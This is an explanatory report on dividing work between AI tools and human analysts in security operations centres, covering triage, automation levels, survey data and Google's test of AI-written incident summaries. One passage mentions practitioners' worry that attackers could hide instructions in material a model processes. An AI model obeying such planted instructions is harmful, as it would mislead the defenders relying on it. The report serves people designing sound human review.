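# Human review and full automation in security operations: where AI summaries are trusted and where judgement is still needed

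## How security teams handle an alert, and where AI and people enter

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Many SOCs work around the clock, and most are small. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, report that the typical team has two to ten people. The team responds to alerts, which are automatic or employee-made reports that something may be wrong and are usually harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that large operations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day and that a negligible fraction are confirmed as break-ins.

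That imbalance is the main reason security teams have turned to AI. Language models can summarize case notes, sort alerts, search logs for evidence and, where a team permits it, act on the results. How closely a person needs to check the output depends on the task.

### One login, from alert to summary

In a hypothetical case, somebody logs in to a payroll clerk's account from Brazil at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, using the correct password. The clerk works in Leeds and has never logged in from outside Britain.

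Microsoft sells a detection for this pattern under the name "Activity from infrequent country". Microsoft says the software stores the places from which each user has connected and raises an alert when a connection comes from somewhere the user has never been or has not been recently. For the first seven days it learns the normal pattern and raises no alerts for new locations, according to Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*. Microsoft lists it among "low-fidelity" detections that may not merit an alert on their own. The user may just be travelling, as in Microsoft's example of an executive on holiday who cannot approve a client's large order because the system has blocked the unusual country.

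The alert appears in the SIEM (security information and event management), the searchable store of the organisation's security logs and alerts. The first decision, called triage, is whether to close the alert as harmless or escalate it to a person for deeper investigation. A tier-1 analyst, the most junior grade, usually decides. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial SOC where the tier-1 analysts in the experiments were master's-level interns with about three months' experience.

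In the clerk's case, the analyst would want to know whether the rule matters for this account, whether there are other alerts around this one, what the account normally does, and whether the Brazilian address is linked to known attacks. If the clerk's manager says she is on holiday in Rio, the analyst closes the alert and labels it. Microsoft offers three labels: true positive for confirmed malicious activity, benign true positive for suspicious but legitimate activity, and false positive for activity that was not malicious. The only record of a closed alert is its label and any note the analyst adds.

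If nobody knows of a trip, the tier-1 analyst opens a case, attaches the evidence and assigns it to someone more senior, because analysts at that level typically have little or no authority to act on an attack (*Ask Me Anything*, 2017). The senior person is then recorded as the owner. Microsoft, for example, tells its customers to assign the incident to a named individual and set its status to "In Progress".

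The investigator, often a tier-2 analyst, now asks the clerk and her manager about the login. He compares the device, browser and operating system with the ones she normally uses, and checks all the account's other activity that night. A mass download, or a new rule that forwards her mail to an outside address, would suggest theft. He should record the searches he ran, what they returned and who told him what.

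Containment limits an attack, for example by disabling an account or cutting a computer off the network. Here it means suspending the clerk's account, resetting her password and choosing a safe time to restore access. The technical step takes a minute. Settling who has the authority to take it is harder, because suspending a payroll account on payday also does damage. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute, advises organisations to write down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and notes that leadership may keep the decision on high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. If an outside company runs the SOC, the contract should set out its authority to act. The log should record the action, the time and who approved it.

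The last step is the incident summary, a short account of what happened, what the team did and what the attack affected. The investigator normally writes it, marks the case as a true positive, names the type of threat and resolves the incident. In Microsoft's product, resolving an incident also resolves every alert linked to it, so one wrong conclusion can close several alerts. The summary then goes to the next shift, the SOC manager and perhaps executives, who are unlikely to reopen the logs.

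Job titles vary more than this sequence does. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) assigns triage to tier 1, investigation to tier 2, and forensics and the search for undetected attackers to tier 3. In a small team, one person may do all of this work.

### Summarising and investigating

AI can be used at any of these steps. At each one it writes a few fluent paragraphs about a case, and these look much the same even though they come from two different kinds of work.

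A summariser takes its facts from the file it is given, whereas an investigator must decide which facts are missing, where to look for them and when to stop looking.

In the clerk's case, the file might hold the alert, the login record and an emailed reply from her account saying that she is travelling and the login was hers. A model asked to summarise the file writes that the user confirmed the login and that the activity was legitimate. The summary matches the file, but whoever has her password may well have access to her mailbox too, in which case the attacker wrote the reply. Somebody needed to phone her. Comparing the summary with the file would not expose the mistake, because the file does not show that this call was needed and never made.

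Older security automation mostly avoided this problem by not trying to investigate. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, it followed a predefined procedure and did not adapt to whatever remained unresolved. An agent is a language model that can run searches or other tools and choose its next step from the results, so it can at least try to investigate.

Tests of AI differ in how much of that work they include. In SIABench, a benchmark that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* discusses, the system receives an alert together with a selected recording of network traffic, so somebody has already decided where to look. In the paper's own ALERT-BENCH, the system starts from a single alert and must search a live SIEM before giving a verdict of harmless or malicious. A good score on the first kind of test gives a buyer rather little evidence of how a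 system would perform on the second.

Human investigations vary in thoroughness, which makes them an imperfect standard of comparison. Kersten and colleagues had five tier-1 analysts think aloud during 400 alert investigations. The median investigation took four actions, rising to eight for alerts from successful attacks. Analysts looked at the behaviour of the internal computer in 97% of cases, but collected each of the other three types of information (whether the alert was relevant, what other alerts surrounded it, and what evidence of an attack existed) in only about half. Stopping early was often sensible. In 24 investigations, an analyst dismissed the alert because the web server had returned "not found", which meant the request had failed. At other times analysts relied on memory or assumption, for example that earlier alerts from the same rule had been harmless. All five analysts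 were interns at one SOC, and experienced staff may investigate differently.

A correct verdict does not guarantee sound reasoning. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese showed 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own European SOC and asked for a decision and a written explanation. The decisions were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of the explanations identified the actual cause of the alert. Neither expertise nor self-confidence correlated with how well analysts explained their decisions. Some participants complained of "missing information", though they had the tools to find it. Moosmann and colleagues do not claim that their small study represents all SOCs, but it is a reason to score verdicts and reasoning separately, for both people and machines.

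### Four ways to divide the work

In the arrangement with the least automation, an AI model drafts the incident summary on the clerk's account, and the investigator corrects and signs it. Nothing changes in any system until she signs.

One step further, AI recommends an action and a person approves it. For example, the model classifies an account as compromised and proposes suspending it, but the suspension takes effect only after a person approves. Both of these are human-in-the-loop arrangements, in which a person must approve an output before it takes effect. Microsoft's device-security product has offered this for years for actions such as removing a suspicious file. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a proposed action waits in a queue and lapses after seven days without an answer, as if an analyst had rejected it. If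 a team doesn't respond in time, the file therefore stays where it is.

Under the third arrangement, usually called human-on-the-loop, the AI acts first, and a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. The account is already suspended when the analyst arrives, and she can restore it. Reversal has limits, because restoring the clerk's access on Wednesday does not get Tuesday's wages paid on time.

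Finally, a team may use full automation, where the AI's output takes effect without routine human review. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) picture analysts at this level periodically auditing the AI's decisions and setting policy, but not taking part in daily operations.

A product's label doesn't reliably show which arrangement a team has. Microsoft's "full automation" setting immediately removes files it classifies as malicious, but lists each removal on a history page and lets an analyst undo it. A team using this setting has a person on the loop only if someone regularly reads that page; otherwise, it has full automation in the strict sense. Microsoft recommends the setting to all customers, and reports that those who used it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those on lower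 levels. This vendor figure doesn't count harmless files removed by mistake, and customers chose their own settings, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The move towards automatic action is not recent. A Microsoft employee posting as israelcohen (2021) announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* that the default for customers testing preview features would change from requiring approval to acting automatically.

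The academic labels are inconsistent too. Mohsin and colleagues define five levels, from fully manual (0) to fully autonomous (4). They title level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe its analysts as supervisors on the loop. It is more reliable to classify a set-up by what happens when nobody responds. In the first two arrangements the AI's output then has no effect, while in the last two it stands.

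Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust that the AI has earned, each on a scale from 0 to 1, while λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The human share of control is 1 − A. The formula reflects a reasonable intuition that complex or risky work needs more human control and that an AI with a good record can be given more freedom. But when T equals 1, the bracket on the right is zero and A is 1, however risky the task. Few organisations would want trust to cancel risk altogether, so the formula is better for illustrating the trade-off than for deciding how much control to give the AI.

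### Measuring a triage system

Another invented example illustrates the terms. A system triages 1,000 alerts, 10 of which are real attacks. It escalates 30 and closes the other 970.

| | Real attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Closed | 2 | 968 | 970 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks, here 1%. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that the system closes as harmless. It equals one minus recall, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, here 8 of 30, or about 27%.

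A sales presentation might report the same result by saying that 99.8% of the system's closures were correct (968 of 970). That is true, but the system still missed a fifth of the attacks. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The system was right on 976 of the 1,000 alerts, or 97.6%, but a system that closed every alert unread would have been right on 990, or 99%, with a recall of zero.

These results depend mostly on the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks. If the total rises to 10,000 alerts, with the same 10 attacks and the same error rates, recall is still 80%, but the system now escalates about 222 harmless alerts alongside the 8 attacks. Precision drops to roughly 3.5%, while the share of correct closures climbs to 99.98%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the alerts are attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in daily use.

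These numbers also depend on what a team counts as an attack. The SOC studied by Kersten and colleagues dismissed failed attempts against internet-facing machines and escalated only successful attacks. A SOC that counted failed attempts as attacks would get a different recall from the same decisions.

### How many teams use AI

In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The survey is the tenth in an annual series by the SANS Institute, a security-training company, and drew 444 qualified responses from people in monitoring and security operations roles. Horizon3.ai, a security vendor, sponsored it.

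The survey question was narrower: "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?" Thirty-six per cent answered yes, and another 43% said the tools were outside the defined workflow "but we are using them", which together make 79%. The remaining respondents said that their SOC prohibits the tools or that they did not know. No option covered teams that were allowed to use AI but did not, which could have pushed some respondents towards the other options. "AI/ML" also includes the statistical alert scoring that SOCs had long before language models. The percentages are shares of respondents, several of whom may work in the same SOC, although the SANS Institute's web page for the survey reports the total as "79% of SOCs".

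Despite those reservations, the 43% matters to anyone setting up human review. Crowley interprets it as analysts adopting tools individually, often with no organisational structure for validating the output. In those cases, no one has chosen among the four arrangements, and the case record may not show that a model contributed to the decision. *REFINE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues in which analysts used language models mainly to help them understand material, and much less to make triage decisions directly.

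## Deciding which tasks to give to AI

Where a SOC has no policy on AI, each analyst decides alone which jobs to hand to a language model. A team can make that decision together by listing its tasks and asking four questions about each:

1. Is all the evidence in the input?
2. Can a person check the output faster than produce it?
3. What does an error cost, and would anyone notice it?
4. Does the answer depend on local knowledge that no log holds?

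The questions are a rule of thumb, not a validated test, but each one reflects a problem that researchers or practitioners have run into.

### Why these four questions

A task is summarising rather than investigating when the evidence it requires is already in the input. If an analyst pastes in a command and asks what it does, the input usually contains enough to answer. If she asks whether the payroll clerk's login from Brazil was legitimate, the answer may depend on a phone call that nobody has made. A practical test is whether a competent stranger could do the task with only the input. If the stranger would have to ask for more information, the AI should ask for it too.

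Checking AI output matters because a person usually remains responsible for the result. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) points out that automation defeats its purpose if verifying the output takes more effort than handling the alert manually. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) tries to quantify this trade-off with a cost model of a SOC, which compares the analyst hours that AI saves with the cost of running it, including time spent validating outputs and redoing tasks the AI got wrong. Across many runs with randomly varied assumptions, most configurations lost money.

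Casoria and colleagues found that, under their more certain assumptions, the most accurate AI models could with high confidence pay back an up-front investment of about 10% of the SOC's baseline operating costs. Full autonomy raised that figure to 80–90%, whereas removing the cost of redoing work raised it only to 20%. However, their calculation holds the quality of the final output at the human level, so it leaves out the damage from an attack that everyone missed. The result is therefore a better reason to start with tasks that people can check quickly than to remove human review.

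A team deciding whether to give a task to AI needs to consider separately how much harm an error would do and how likely someone is to notice it. A false alarm may waste an hour of an investigator's time, but the investigation reveals the mistake. An attack that the AI closes as harmless can do far more damage, and nothing prompts anyone to look at it again. Occasional spot checks offer limited protection because real attacks are so rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites a measurement at one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, an analyst who reread 50 randomly chosen closed alerts a day would find a real attack about once every 200 days, even if the AI had closed every attack as harmless.

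AI also makes errors when it lacks local knowledge. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a SOC manager reports that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night do look like data theft, and the model had no information about the backup schedule. A team can write down some local knowledge, such as a backup timetable. It is harder to keep a current record of who is travelling, which odd request a director approved by phone, or which server the business cannot lose for an hour. If the team can't keep the information up to date, the decision should stay with someone who has it.

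### Seven tasks compared

The table gives answers for a typical SOC. One of its tasks, ranking vulnerabilities, means deciding which software weaknesses to fix first.

| Task | Evidence in the input? | Quicker to check than to do? | Cost of an error, and would anyone notice? | Local knowledge? | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a command | Yes, for what it does | Usually, from documentation or a test run | Low, unless the explanation settles the verdict; the analyst may notice | Only to judge whether someone had permission to run it | AI explains; analyst decides what it means for the case |
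| Drafting a report | Yes, if the case file is complete | Yes, for the person who investigated | Moderate; later readers rarely see the logs and may not notice | A little | AI drafts; investigator corrects and signs |
| Collecting context on an alert | No, but AI can fetch much of it | Yes, if each item comes with its source | Moderate; a wrong item is easier to notice than a missing one | Some, to know where to look | AI searches with read-only access; analyst decides |
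| Ranking vulnerabilities | Partly; the importance of each machine is often missing | For the top of the list, but not the rest | A late repair; perhaps nobody notices until an attack | Yes | AI proposes an order; people who know the systems adjust it |
| Closing an alert | Seldom | Often not | A missed attack; probably nobody notices | Often | AI recommends; a person decides, except for narrow types of alert that the team has tested |
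| Confirming an attack | Seldom | Sometimes, if one piece of evidence settles it | Wasted work and disruption; responders usually notice | Often | AI gathers evidence; a person confirms |
| Judging an attack's scope | No | No | The attacker may keep access after the clean-up; probably nobody notices | Yes | A person leads; AI runs searches |

A team should ask for stronger evidence before it lets AI close alerts than before it lets AI escalate them. If the AI wrongly confirms an attack on the clerk's account, somebody contacts the clerk, hears about her holiday and corrects the record. This causes some disruption, particularly if the team has already suspended the account. But nobody contacts her if the AI wrongly closes the alert, so the error can go unnoticed.

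Judging the scope of an incident is hard to delegate to AI because the most important findings are negative. To check a finding such as "No other accounts were affected", a reviewer must know which accounts the AI searched, over what period, and whether the relevant logs existed. The reviewer often ends up repeating the search.

When a task does badly on the four questions, the team can often split it. Closing an alert involves looking things up and then deciding, and the lookups are much easier to delegate. Banstola and colleagues built their system on this principle during 14 months of fieldwork at the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as tier-1 analysts. They found that judgement took up only a small part of the time spent on an alert, and that much of a shift went on copying values between browser tabs.

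Their "Companion" is an agent that does this copying. It checks whether outside services flag an internet address as malicious, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, and finds that machine's name and owner. It then drafts a report in the format analysts already use. Its tools can only read data, so a failed run wastes an investigation but does no other damage. The researchers later added a screenshot of each lookup so that analysts can check the draft against it.

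Experienced analysts could choose whether to use the Companion for the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, they reused its output in the closing report. The heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket, based on their own estimates of how long manual work took. Banstola and colleagues attribute the uptake largely to how easily analysts could verify the output.

Reuse does not prove that the reports were right. Most alerts at the university were harmless, so a system that overlooked a rare attack could still have produced very reusable reports. The analysts also chose which tickets to use the system on. The study provides good evidence for letting AI collect context, but little for letting it close the ticket.

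### What analysts ask a model to do

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors and responds to threats for its customers. Three researchers read each query and classified it by purpose.

Analysts wanted help understanding, analysing or writing commands in 31% of queries, typically asking "what does [x] do". Another 22% concerned text, with requests such as "make this better", and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in about 4% of all queries. The exchanges were brief, and 57% of the 532 conversations with more than one query had only two.

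The two most popular uses are also the two that do best in the table. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from the Australian science agency that analysed the data, describes most of the work as routine and low-risk. That is fair for polishing an email, but explaining a command carries more risk when the analyst relies on the explanation to decide the case. If an analyst closes an alert because the model described a script as only installing updates, the verdict has in effect come from the model, although Singh and colleagues would have counted the query as a request for an explanation.

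Singh and colleagues interpret the 4% as a sign that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. Another possible explanation is that analysts often couldn't give GPT-4 the evidence it needed for a verdict, so they had little reason to ask for one. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data. The same analysts might ask different questions of a 2026 agent that can search the SIEM.

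Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were in a low-use group. Leaving out the heaviest users did not change the ranking of the most common tasks, so the ranking is fairly reliable for this one company. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or led to better decisions. They report that one analyst stopped using the tool after two wrong answers in a row, while others kept using it after apparent errors.

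### What practitioners consider feasible

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who attack their own organisation to test its defences. All had experience with language models. Each participant proposed uses for the models and placed them on a grid by likely impact and feasibility. Together, they proposed 15 distinct uses.

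Participants rated report writing high on both value and feasibility. Almost all of them also found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, which is published information about attackers and their methods. They saw incident analysis as valuable but not yet feasible. They also rated finding anomalies in raw logs as low in feasibility, partly because alarms need to behave predictably and partly because there is so much data. One security chief said their team generated millions of log entries a day.

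Participants had more mixed views on triage. They thought an AI triage tool would be feasible and useful, especially if it could compare new alerts with past ones, but most wanted it to assist analysts rather than replace them. None reported having built a tool that used past alerts. One analyst who had tried AI triage without them found the output too generic for customers' systems.

Some organisations had gone further. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had deployed a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from distant places within an implausibly short time. The clerk's Brazilian login is a similar case. One analyst argued that acting late was riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Another considered automated action too dangerous. Both could be right about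 their own organisations, because the harm from locking an account varies. Locking the clerk's account, for example, does more harm on payday than on other days.

The participants mostly blamed their own SOCs for the models' failures. They said that security tools did not work well together and that teams could not give the model the data it needed. Thurner and colleagues caution that the participants, as security experts, may misjudge why a model makes mistakes. If missing data is the problem, buying a better model will not solve it. If the models were the problem, some of the low feasibility ratings may already be out of date, because the interviews began in early 2025 and focused on general-purpose models.

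Thurner and colleagues also asked about five risks. In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance highest, mainly because they feared it would lead to missed attacks. They also considered hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements, serious. They rated the impact of leaked data as high but thought that running models on their own premises would largely solve the problem. However, 19 of the 25 said they used commercial cloud models in their SOC. They were less worried about bias or about models becoming outdated as threats changed. Many raised, unprompted, the risk that attackers could manipulate the model itself, for instance by hiding instructions in material it processes.

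Most participants said they wanted a person to verify the output, but a few admitted that they did not always do so. The manager with the backup problem said that when a tool works well, someone skips a review, and skipping becomes a habit. Participants also recommended other safeguards more often than they used them. Nearly everyone suggested having the model retrieve relevant documents before answering, but only one participant reported doing it.

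### Where survey respondents draw the line

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from a larger sample of 536 IT and security professionals. Respondents were asked in which areas they were confident in AI decisions made without human interaction, and could choose more than one.

| Area | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Ranking vulnerabilities | 40% |
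| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage | 37% |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley says practitioners are "comfortable" letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm a true positive. The difference is real, but "comfortable" overstates their confidence, since slightly fewer than half of the respondents expressed confidence even for classifying threats.

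The order broadly agrees with the four questions, since structured tasks rank above those that need context. Triage fits less well, because more respondents trusted AI with it than with confirming a threat, even though an error in triage can close the alert for a real attack without anyone noticing. The survey does not define the terms, so some respondents may have pictured triage as sorting a queue that a person would still read. The 37% is therefore weak evidence for letting AI close alerts.

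Respondents also use AI for work that many of them do not trust it to do alone. Incident investigation was the most common use, at 47%, ahead of anomaly detection and automated incident response at 39% each. Thurner's participants, by contrast, thought it was not yet feasible to use AI for incident analysis. The two results are compatible if people use AI for parts of an investigation and make the final judgement themselves, but Bromiley does not report how often they do this.

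Sixty-three per cent of respondents reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% in 2025. They mentioned false alarms, difficulty recognising new threats and confident statements that were wrong. Active use of AI in respondents' security strategies also grew, from 50% to 78%, so the rise in reported shortcomings does not show that the tools got worse. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor quoted in the report, thinks teams are now using AI at a scale that exposes its weaknesses.

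Bromiley also reports that about two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the previous 12 months: 23% reported one to five times, 20% six to ten, 13% eleven to twenty and 9% more than twenty. Another 32% said it had never happened.

These figures count errors without accounting for how often each team used AI. A team that AI misled 25 times in 10,000 uses would appear in the worst group, even though its error rate (0.25%) is lower than that of a team misled five times in 100 uses (5%). People can also report only the errors they know about. If the AI closed an alert about a real attack and nobody found out, the team might honestly answer "never".

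The sample is skewed, as every respondent's organisation was using AI or planning to, and only 10% of respondents were SOC analysts. The SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Microsoft and Google, whose AI products are among those respondents use most.

### Trust and reliability

None of these figures shows whether people are giving the right tasks to AI. Finding out would require comparing the AI's decisions with the correct ones, and most respondents' organisations do not appear to make the most relevant comparison. According to Bromiley, 45% measure the time and cost that AI saves, but only 25% track its recall, the share of real attacks it detects. A tool that closes alerts quickly would score well on the first measure even if it missed many attacks.

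Distrust can be misplaced too. The 30% figure for confirming a threat might be justified by experience, or it might reflect an old tool, poor data or a general unease about handing over the decision. A SOC can't learn from a survey which of these explains the figure, or how a particular product will handle the SOC's own backups, travelling staff and unusual servers.

Bromiley told Help Net Security that users should learn how a tool fails and verify its output "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". In her ordinary work, an analyst can learn a good deal about how AI fails at explaining commands, because she sees the command and the explanation together. She gets very little feedback when AI closes alerts, so the team has to investigate a set of alerts independently and compare the results with the AI's verdicts before it can know whether its trust is justified.

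## Using AI to write an incident summary, and checking it

Many analysts would gladly hand over drafting the report, one of the seven tasks compared above. An engineer at a large security provider told Thurner and colleagues that analysts don't much like writing reports and that the quality varies. An engineer at a smaller provider was testing AI-written report text at the time of the interview and was unsure whether it would satisfy customers. That provider's SOC has since put it into production.

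Managers, auditors and lawyers all read incident summaries, so a mistake in one can have legal consequences. Google (2024) announced on its security blog that AI had helped its staff write these summaries 51% faster and had improved their quality. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), also from Google, describes a much more detailed test with less favourable results.

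### How Google tested the summaries

The researchers took 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of malware, phishing, cloud intrusion, exposed credentials and coin mining (in which an attacker uses a company's computers to generate cryptocurrency). Analysts had written the original summaries at the time, probably without help from AI.

Kramer and colleagues then gave each case file, without its final summary, to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2024. The file held the alert details and the comments analysts had recorded as they worked. Using a prompt that Google's response team had already refined, the researchers told the model to write two or three factual sentences for a junior colleague, without assumptions, technical words, code or dates.

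Eighteen Google security analysts took part between July and December 2024, 12 of them with more than ten years' experience. In the first experiment, 15 analysts read case files and chose the better of two summaries, one written by a person and one by the model. The researchers labelled them A and B in random order and asked the analysts to explain each choice. One analyst complained of "many hallucinations" in a human summary, apparently thinking the AI had written it.

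### Unedited AI summaries

The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the AI summary in 83 (39%). The last two columns of the table show the share of comparisons in which they criticised the AI summary for leaving out important details or getting facts wrong.

| Type of incident | Preferred human | Preferred AI | AI text lacked details | AI text had factual errors |
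|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 79% | 21% | 62% | 40% |
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Exposed credentials | 60% | 40% | 38% | 43% |
| Coin mining | 49% | 51% | 26% | 42% |
| Phishing | 49% | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 61% | 39% | 35% | 42% |

The AI did worst on malware incidents because its summaries left out more detail. Its factual errors were about as common there as elsewhere. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it is hard to explain in two or three sentences, without technical words, how malware got in and what it did.

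The analysts were almost evenly split on which summaries they preferred for phishing and coin mining incidents, although they often found factual errors in the AI's text. They sometimes preferred a summary they knew was partly wrong, so a preference score is a poor substitute for a count of errors.

The AI summaries also had strengths. In 41% of comparisons, analysts credited the AI text with relevant details, many of which the human text lacked. One human summary omitted how the attacker got in and the extra accounts they created. Analysts praised the AI text as more readable in 14% of comparisons and criticised its readability in only 2%. They also found factual errors in human summaries, though in only 4% of comparisons. One person wrote that an attacker had compromised a whole cluster of servers when it was a single virtual machine.

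The 42% figure is a share of comparisons, not of summaries. About four analysts judged each AI summary, so one bad summary could count several times. But the analysts were explaining a choice and were not told to list every mistake, so they may have left some out.

### Why a summariser needs security knowledge

Some of the factual errors look like misreadings, but avoiding them requires an understanding of security work. One AI summary gave Google's internal codename for the incident as the name of the malware. Both are odd-looking proper nouns, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how response teams label their cases. Anyone who searched for that codename to learn what the malware does would find nothing useful.

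Another AI summary wrongly implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran. The first stage had run, and the software had stopped only the second. Malware often starts with a small program that brings in the rest. Somebody has to find out what that first stage did, whereas malware that never ran may need little more than deletion.

In a third case, the model wrote that a support engineer had "immediately advised the user to change their credentials". The file contained only an analyst's recommendation that the engineer do so. A manager reading the summary would assume the user had received the advice, and might never ask whether the user had changed the password.

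An analyst who later edited AI drafts found a similar problem with the reason for closing a case. According to the draft, the team had closed it because no action was needed, but the reason in the closing note was a lack of supporting data. The draft's wording suggests that the team looked and found nothing wrong, when it didn't have the data to tell.

In each of these cases the correct information was in the file. But analysts write down theories in a case file as they work, and rarely go back to delete the ones they abandon. Kramer and colleagues note that a file can contain contradictory or outdated statements. To summarise it, a model has to decide which statements still hold, who did what, and which details affect how serious the incident was. These are small investigative judgements, so a task can require security reasoning even when all the evidence is in the input.

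AI summaries can also omit important findings. One summary of an exposed key left out the finding that there was no evidence of anyone using it. That might look like a minor negative result to someone skimming the file, but it is probably the most important sentence in the case for the key's owner.

Other errors were made-up facts, which a model can avoid without security knowledge. One AI summary included the false claim that a project owner was working to improve security, and another included the false claim that the team was working with a manufacturer. The model also guessed how a key had leaked, despite being told to make no assumptions, so a team can't rely on such an instruction to prevent guesses.

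### AI drafts that analysts corrected

In the second experiment, analysts edited 75 AI drafts and wrote 67 other summaries from scratch. They reported correcting factual errors in 59% of the drafts, though some of these needed only a little correction. This is higher than the 42% in the first experiment, perhaps because the researchers asked about factual errors directly this time. The median edit changed 27% of the text, and about one draft in four needed almost no change.

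Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, against 310 for writing from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), meaning a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if editing saved no time. Both averages include the time analysts spent learning an unfamiliar case. An investigator would already know the case, so the saving in daily work might be proportionally larger, but the study can't confirm this. The study offers little support for Google's earlier figure of 51%, though Google may have measured that differently.

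Analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the AI drafts and harder for 17%. Of the 13 who answered a survey afterwards, seven preferred working from AI drafts and five preferred writing without AI. One said AI summaries worked "like a charm" when the facts were right, but when they were made up, checking took longer than writing the summary would have.

Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier experiments then compared the 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%, and rated the two as about equal in 11%. Malware was no longer a weak point, as the analysts preferred the edited draft in 79% of the malware comparisons.

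This is the best evidence for letting AI write a first draft, but it probably overstates the AI's contribution. Analysts had written the original summaries during their ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors were taking part in a study and had a list of what a good summary contains. A fairer comparison would have used the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may have affected the result.

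The two judges also gave only preferences, and nobody counted the factual errors left after editing, so the 77% does not show how many errors the editors missed. The drafts that analysts barely changed may have been correct, or the analysts may have missed errors in them.

### Newer tests and better-organised evidence

A 2026 model may well make fewer of these mistakes. Kramer and colleagues ran their study before Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 were available, and they expected better models and prompts to improve the results. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) tested AI on incident reports more recently, but its main model was Llama-2-13B, from 2023, so the study is more useful for its method than as a measure of progress.

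DeepFaith is a system that turns the output of an automated defence system into a short report. It first converts that output into labelled fields, such as the stage of the attack, the order of events and the reason for the response. The language model writes a report from these fields. The system then splits the report into separate claims, looks for evidence for each one and calculates a score:

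F = number of claims supported by the evidence ÷ total number of claims

If F is below 0.8, the model must rewrite the report. In tests on simulated attacks, the average score was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same model without the labelled fields or the check, so the share of unsupported claims fell from 32% to 8%. Events the system could not match to any evidence fell from 21.4% to 6.1%, and timing errors fell from 25.8% to 11.2%.

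Much of the benefit seems to come from organising the evidence. When Phan and colleagues removed the final check, the score dropped only to 0.86. Several newer but smaller models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, scored 0.84 to 0.90 with the full system. A SOC could apply this idea by having analysts label each case note as observed, suspected, recommended or done. These labels might have prevented the error about the support engineer, although nobody has tested this on Google's cases.

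A high score is only limited evidence of a good report. A report can pass with one claim in five unsupported. The "evidence" is the defence system's own reading of the attack, so a report that accurately repeated a mistaken reading would still score perfectly. F also does not measure omissions. Phan and colleagues measured them separately and found that reports built from fixed templates rarely invented events but often left out critical evidence.

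DeepFaith used an old model and simulated attacks, so its results do not update Google's 42%. A SOC that needs a current figure can repeat Google's comparison on its own closed cases with the product it plans to use.

### Checking a summary against the case file

A person can use DeepFaith's method by hand and check more than its score measures. The checker finds the case note that supports each claim in the summary, then reads the notes from beginning to end for anything important the summary omits. Finally, she checks the four things readers are most likely to act on: cause, scope, severity and remediation (removing the attacker and repairing the damage).

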